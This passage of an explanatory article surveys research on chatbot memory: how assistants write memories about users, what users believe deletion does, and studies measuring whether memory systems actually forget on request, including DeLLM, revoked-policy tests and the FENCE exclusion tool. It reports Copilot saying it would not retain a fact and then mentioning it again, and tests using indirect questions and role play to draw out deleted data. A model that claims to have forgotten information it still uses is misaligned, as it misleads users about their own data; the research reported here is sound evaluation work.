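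A check built from an outdated rule could be harder to get around than the rule itself, because telling the agent to trust the existing code would not unblock a command the check had blocked. Sharma's tool stores each check with the sentence it came from, so a programmer can see which rule is responsible and edit or disable the check.

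## Chatbot memories that users inspect and ask to delete

Programmers can read every rule in an instruction file. Chatbot users have a harder time knowing what they have taught, because the chatbot itself writes most of the notes about them in its memory store.

During or after a conversation, a language model picks out details that may be useful later, such as "User is vegetarian". The software saves each detail with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user sends a new message, the software searches for the records most similar to it and copies them into the prompt. A record helps only if this search finds it. A request for dinner ideas will probably bring up "User is vegetarian", but a question about what to bring to a neighbor's barbecue might not.

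### Corrections that carried over to new questions

An early system, TeachMe, showed that corrections stored this way can improve answers to questions that nobody has corrected (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022, *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*). TeachMe gave reasons for each answer so that users could find the mistaken belief behind an error. In one example, it answered that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user added that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe tried again, but its new reasons included the false belief that magnets attract copper, which the user also corrected. With both corrections in memory, it then correctly answered a question about a copper pan.

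TeachMe searched its memory by matching words and retrieved up to five corrections per question. It tried to build an argument from each correction and one without any corrections, then gave the answer whose argument scored highest.

Eight people from the researchers' own organization spent an average of 19 minutes correcting TeachMe's answers to five questions, each about a different science fact. TeachMe's average score on 26 hidden questions about the same facts rose from 38 to 55 percent. The researchers had picked facts that TeachMe struggled with, which left more room for improvement than usual. In a larger test, a simulated teacher supplied the key fact for every training question that TeachMe got wrong, and accuracy on 500 hidden questions rose from 72.6 to 77.0 percent.

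Across the eight users, corrections changed 41 answers from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. When asked which animal breathes with gills, TeachMe retrieved a user's statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns and changed its answer from salmon to penguins. Other corrections had no effect because the search missed them. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 failures from the larger test and found that in 27 of them, the needed fact was in memory but was not retrieved. A teacher who sees the same mistake again can't tell whether the correction was unclear or the search failed to find it.

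### Who writes the memories

Unlike TeachMe's users, who supplied the corrections themselves, ChatGPT's users rarely ask it to remember anything. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed chat histories donated by 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. They found 2,050 memory entries and searched the message before each one for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4 percent, followed such a request.

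Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same pattern among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A word search that covered several languages and allowed for typing errors found no explicit request before over 95 percent of entries. The search could have missed unusual requests, but it would have to have missed a great many to change this result.

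Dash and colleagues judged 84 percent of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had written. But 52 percent contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure, and 28 percent contained personal data as European law defines it. The last figure is approximate because they used a language model to label the personal data, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74 percent of the time on average.

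Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits. Someone who mentions a week of bad sleep might, for example, get a memory entry about insomnia. Users never wrote the mistaken part, so they have no particular reason to look for it.

Both studies examined individual entries that ChatGPT had saved during conversations. OpenAI has since moved further from that design. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a background process that combines information from many chats and updates it over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes a past trip once July is over. This should leave fewer outdated entries for users to fix, but a single statement can now have several sources, and users may have more trouble finding them all. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has concluded, but the summary omits some details, according to OpenAI's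 help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

### What users believe they are deleting

People's ideas about how a chatbot's memory works affect how they try to remove something from it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only as long as the current conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group described software that summarizes conversations or extracts important points, which is closest to how a memory store works. Many said they didn't know how it worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

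Users who believe that a chatbot's memory ends with the conversation may start a new chat and assume that the old facts are gone. Others may see no point in deleting anything because they believe the model has absorbed those facts. They are confusing stored memories with model training, but their belief has some basis, since OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off.

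In *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 15 people used a chatbot with ordinary memory controls and imagined that they had shared something they didn't want it to keep. Only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. Asking in the chat is the most natural way to withdraw information, but it works only if the software then deletes it.

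### How a deleted fact survives

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, uses a conversation about living in Paris to show why deletion is difficult. In our extended version, Lena tells a chatbot that she lives in Paris and later asks where to go running. By the time she deletes the saved entry, the fact is in several other places.

| Where the fact is | What is there | After Lena deletes the saved entry |
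|---|---|---|
| Saved entry | "Lives in Paris" | Gone |
| Summary of the user | "A nurse in Paris who is training for a marathon" | Remains until the software rebuilds it |
| Lena's original message | "I live in Paris" | Remains in the chat history |
| A later reply | A running route along the Seine | Remains in the chat history |
| An inference | "Probably speaks French" | Remains |

Lena could search for "Paris" and delete every entry that contains the word, but the running route and the inference would remain. If she then asked for weekend plans, the software could retrieve the route, and the model could work out her city from it. A background process that reads old chats could also recreate the deleted entry.

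OpenAI's help page gives similar warnings. To remove a saved memory, users have to delete the entry and the chat where they first shared the information, and also remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps. Deleting only the chat may leave the saved memory in place. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces how often ChatGPT brings something up but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Lena could follow all these steps and still miss the running route if she didn't realize that it revealed her city.

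Ohrimenko demonstrated the problem on three commercial chatbots. ChatGPT repeated a fact soon after a request to forget it. Microsoft's Copilot said it would not retain a fact, and the user had also removed it from the saved memories, but Copilot referred to it again because it was still in the chat history. Google's Gemini lets users delete individual messages, but its replies still contained clues to the deleted information. These single examples show that deletion can fail in these ways, but not how often it does.

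Claude's users also have both memories and past conversations to check. They can edit or delete individual memories or erase them all, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*. Claude leaves sensitive topics such as health and religion out of its memory unless the user opts in. It can also search old conversations, which users can turn off with a separate switch, according to Anthropic's help pages. Incognito chats stay out of both the memory and the chat history, but Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*.

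### Requests that never reach the store

In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often requests to forget succeed. They generated 50 long conversations containing 135 requests. Some covered a single fact, and others covered a category, a period of time, or a conclusion the chatbot could draw from other facts. Users could also ask the chatbot to replace an old value with a new one.

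A system that never stored a fact would seem to have forgotten it. Xie and colleagues therefore made a control copy of every conversation, with small talk in place of the requests. Except in cases of replacement, a system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it recalled that fact in the control copy. The researchers also asked about three unrelated facts per conversation to catch systems that deleted too much. They used indirect questions, role play and other tactics to try to draw out the deleted information.

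The table shows results for several memory systems that developers can add to a chatbot. For comparison, one chatbot had no separate memory store and received the whole conversation in its prompt. The model was GPT-5.6 Luna except where noted.

| System | Recalled in the control copy | Forgotten on request | Unrelated facts kept | Tricks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
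| Mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |
| A-MEM | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% |

To rank the systems, Xie and colleagues combined these measures with a test of whether the system could still learn a similar fact afterwards:

score = √(forgotten × tricks resisted) × √(unrelated facts kept × new facts learned)

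Because the terms are multiplied, a system that erases everything or nothing scores zero. LangMem with the DeepSeek model scored highest, at √(0.406 × 0.357) × √(0.740 × 0.895), or 0.31. The last term is the share of new facts it learned, 89.5 percent.

Most requests failed because the software never acted on them. The simplest system stored "forget my address" as one more message. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them, so a later request can't change them. A-MEM can't delete notes either, but it sometimes rewrites a related note when new information arrives, which may explain why it did better.

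Other systems removed or withheld too much. LangMem deleted facts that no request had mentioned, including a user's street address. But its figure of 20 percent for unrelated facts exaggerates the problem, because a fact counted as kept only if LangMem could also recall it in the control copy, where its recall was poor. With the DeepSeek model, the chatbot that had the whole conversation in its prompt failed 81 questions about unrelated facts, 66 of them by replying that it didn't have the information.

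Replacing a fact worked much better than deleting one. With both GPT-5.6 Luna and the DeepSeek model, every system gave the new value at least 61.9 percent of the time. But the old value usually remained in memory, and trick questions could bring it out. This may satisfy a user who is correcting an old address, but it would not satisfy someone trying to remove a diagnosis.

No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests. That standard is very strict, because a system had to answer about ten questions correctly to satisfy even a request about one fact. A system that answered each question correctly 80 percent of the time, independently, would satisfy only about 11 percent of such requests. The rates for individual questions are more informative, and they are also low. The conversations were artificial, and the tests didn't include the memory features of commercial chatbots.

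### Recording which replies used a message

Ohrimenko proposes a stricter definition of deletion. When a user deletes a message, the software should also delete every reply that the model wrote with that message in its prompt, every reply written with one of those replies in its prompt, and so on. The software can do this only if it has recorded what was in each prompt.

Suppose Lena's statement about Paris is message 1 in a conversation of eight, in which the chatbot's replies have even numbers:

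| Reply | Messages in its prompt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 and 7 |

Deleting message 1 also deletes replies 2, 4 and 8, one of which contains the running route. Reply 6 and Lena's other messages remain. Limiting the chatbot to its most recent messages would not achieve the same thing, because reply 4 could still contain the information after message 1 had dropped out of the prompt, and reply 8 could then be based on reply 4.

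The definition works badly with ordinary chatbots, which usually include the previous exchange in every prompt. Each reply then depends on the one before it, so deleting the first message would also mean deleting every later reply. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by including at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the new one.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on invented personal facts and on profiles of fictional authors. The table shows how often each system correctly answered questions about the facts before and after a request to delete them. The ordinary chatbot kept the whole conversation in its prompt, along with an instruction to delete anything the user asked it to.

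| System and model | Personal facts: before | After | Author profiles: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, GPT-4.1 nano | 100% | 96% | 75% | 70% |
| Ordinary chatbot, GPT-5 nano | 100% | 98.5% | 89% | 95% |
| DeLLM, GPT-4.1 nano | 100% | 2.5% | 95% | 27.5% |
| DeLLM, GPT-5 nano | 100% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 37.5% |

Models with no memory got about a third of those questions right by guessing, so DeLLM's figures of 27.5 and 37.5 percent don't mean that it kept a third of the profiles. The ordinary chatbot with GPT-5 nano answered more questions correctly after the deletion requests than before, possibly because each request repeated the fact shortly before the question about it. These were small models, and newer ones may be better at withholding a fact on request, but the fact would still be in the prompt.

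Deletions did not lower DeLLM's accuracy on the facts that users had not asked it to delete. On a set of long conversations between people, however, its shorter prompts, which gave the model only five messages, lowered accuracy from 84 to 79 percent with GPT-4.1 nano and from 76 to 69 percent with GPT-5 nano. The shorter prompts raised accuracy on the author profiles, perhaps because the model had less irrelevant text to read.

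A simpler remedy is to delete every message that resembles the request. In a test on 20 sets of personal facts, the chatbot could still answer 9 percent of the questions about deleted facts under one setting, and its accuracy on the other facts fell from 100 to 86 percent. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a much broader setting, which lowered accuracy on the other facts to 25.8 percent. The comparison doesn't show how much of DeLLM's advantage came from its record of dependencies, because DeLLM also put fewer messages in each prompt.

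The record also doesn't track how the user's own messages relate to each other, only how the model's replies depend on earlier messages. If Lena had separately written that she runs along the Seine, that message would remain after the deletion. Real users may also describe the statement they want deleted loosely, a difficulty the tests avoided by specifying it exactly. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the software is about to delete, with the reasons, and asking them to confirm.

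### Facts marked as revoked but still in use

Some memory systems keep outdated facts so that an organization can later check what its rules used to be. They mark the old fact as revoked and store its replacement beside it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five such systems kept the old fact away from the agents that used them.

None did so in every case. When a change of policy arrived as ordinary text, three of the systems stored both versions without marking the old one as revoked. Another recorded the change but didn't pass the mark on to the application. In a separate test, the researchers made sure the old policy was marked as revoked. Two systems still returned it and ranked it above the current policy, though one did this only after the researchers changed a default setting. Agents using these two systems followed the revoked policy in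 43 percent of trials. They saw only the text of both policies, without the mark, so they had no reliable way to tell which one was current.

The most effective remedy was to filter out revoked facts before the agent read anything, which reduced that 43 percent to zero. Telling the agent to ignore outdated facts reduced it only to 37 percent. Coding agents with outdated instruction files did much better when given a similar sentence, but theirs specified which source to trust.

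A filter can't help when the system never marked the old fact, so Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictions among the retrieved facts and withholds the older one. It prevented some unsafe actions that the filter could not, but it also withheld about one in six current facts when policies arrived as ordinary text. With two of the systems, agents did slightly worse with the guard than with no protection. An earlier version used a rule to choose between contradictory facts when it couldn't determine which was older. It sometimes withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, so the guard now keeps both and reports the conflict.

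### Choosing in advance what not to keep

Keeping a fact out of memory would be easier than removing every trace of it later. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted to approve memories before the chatbot saved them, and to control what it inferred. Approving each memory could become tiresome, since ChatGPT creates so many without being asked. Xu and colleagues instead let users set rules for whole categories.

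FENCE is a system that lets users choose which categories of information to keep out of a chatbot's memory. The categories come from 179 incidents, collected from 146 people, in which someone told a chatbot something they later wanted it to forget. Some of the 15 categories are conventional, such as health and finances. Others, such as a negative self-image or conflict with a friend, are not usually on lists of sensitive data. A language model checks each message, and if it detects a category the user chose, the system keeps the whole conversation out of memory. The chatbot can still use the information in that conversation.

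The 15 people who had tried the ordinary memory controls also tried FENCE. Twelve found its handling of memory easier to understand, and ratings of trust and usability also rose, but mental effort did not clearly fall. The ratings come from a single session with fictional scenarios, so they don't show whether people would still trust FENCE after weeks of seeing its mistakes.

Those mistakes could be common. On a test set of 1,300 messages, the model that FENCE used found 82 percent of the category labels that people had assigned, and 68 percent of the labels it assigned were correct. A larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94 percent, but only 66 percent of its labels were correct. Some wrong labels would make no difference, because another protected category applied to the same message. Others would keep an ordinary conversation out of memory and, under FENCE's default settings, delete it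 after 24 hours unless the user intervened.

FENCE can correctly label content as sensitive and still exclude something the user wants remembered. One participant pointed out that a novelist might want the chatbot to remember a character's traumatic past, which FENCE would treat as sensitive. The same participant objected to excluding a whole conversation because of one part of it, since a long chat can contain months of unrelated work. Another suggested removing only the sensitive details, which would preserve more useful context but require the software to recognize every later message that revealed them.
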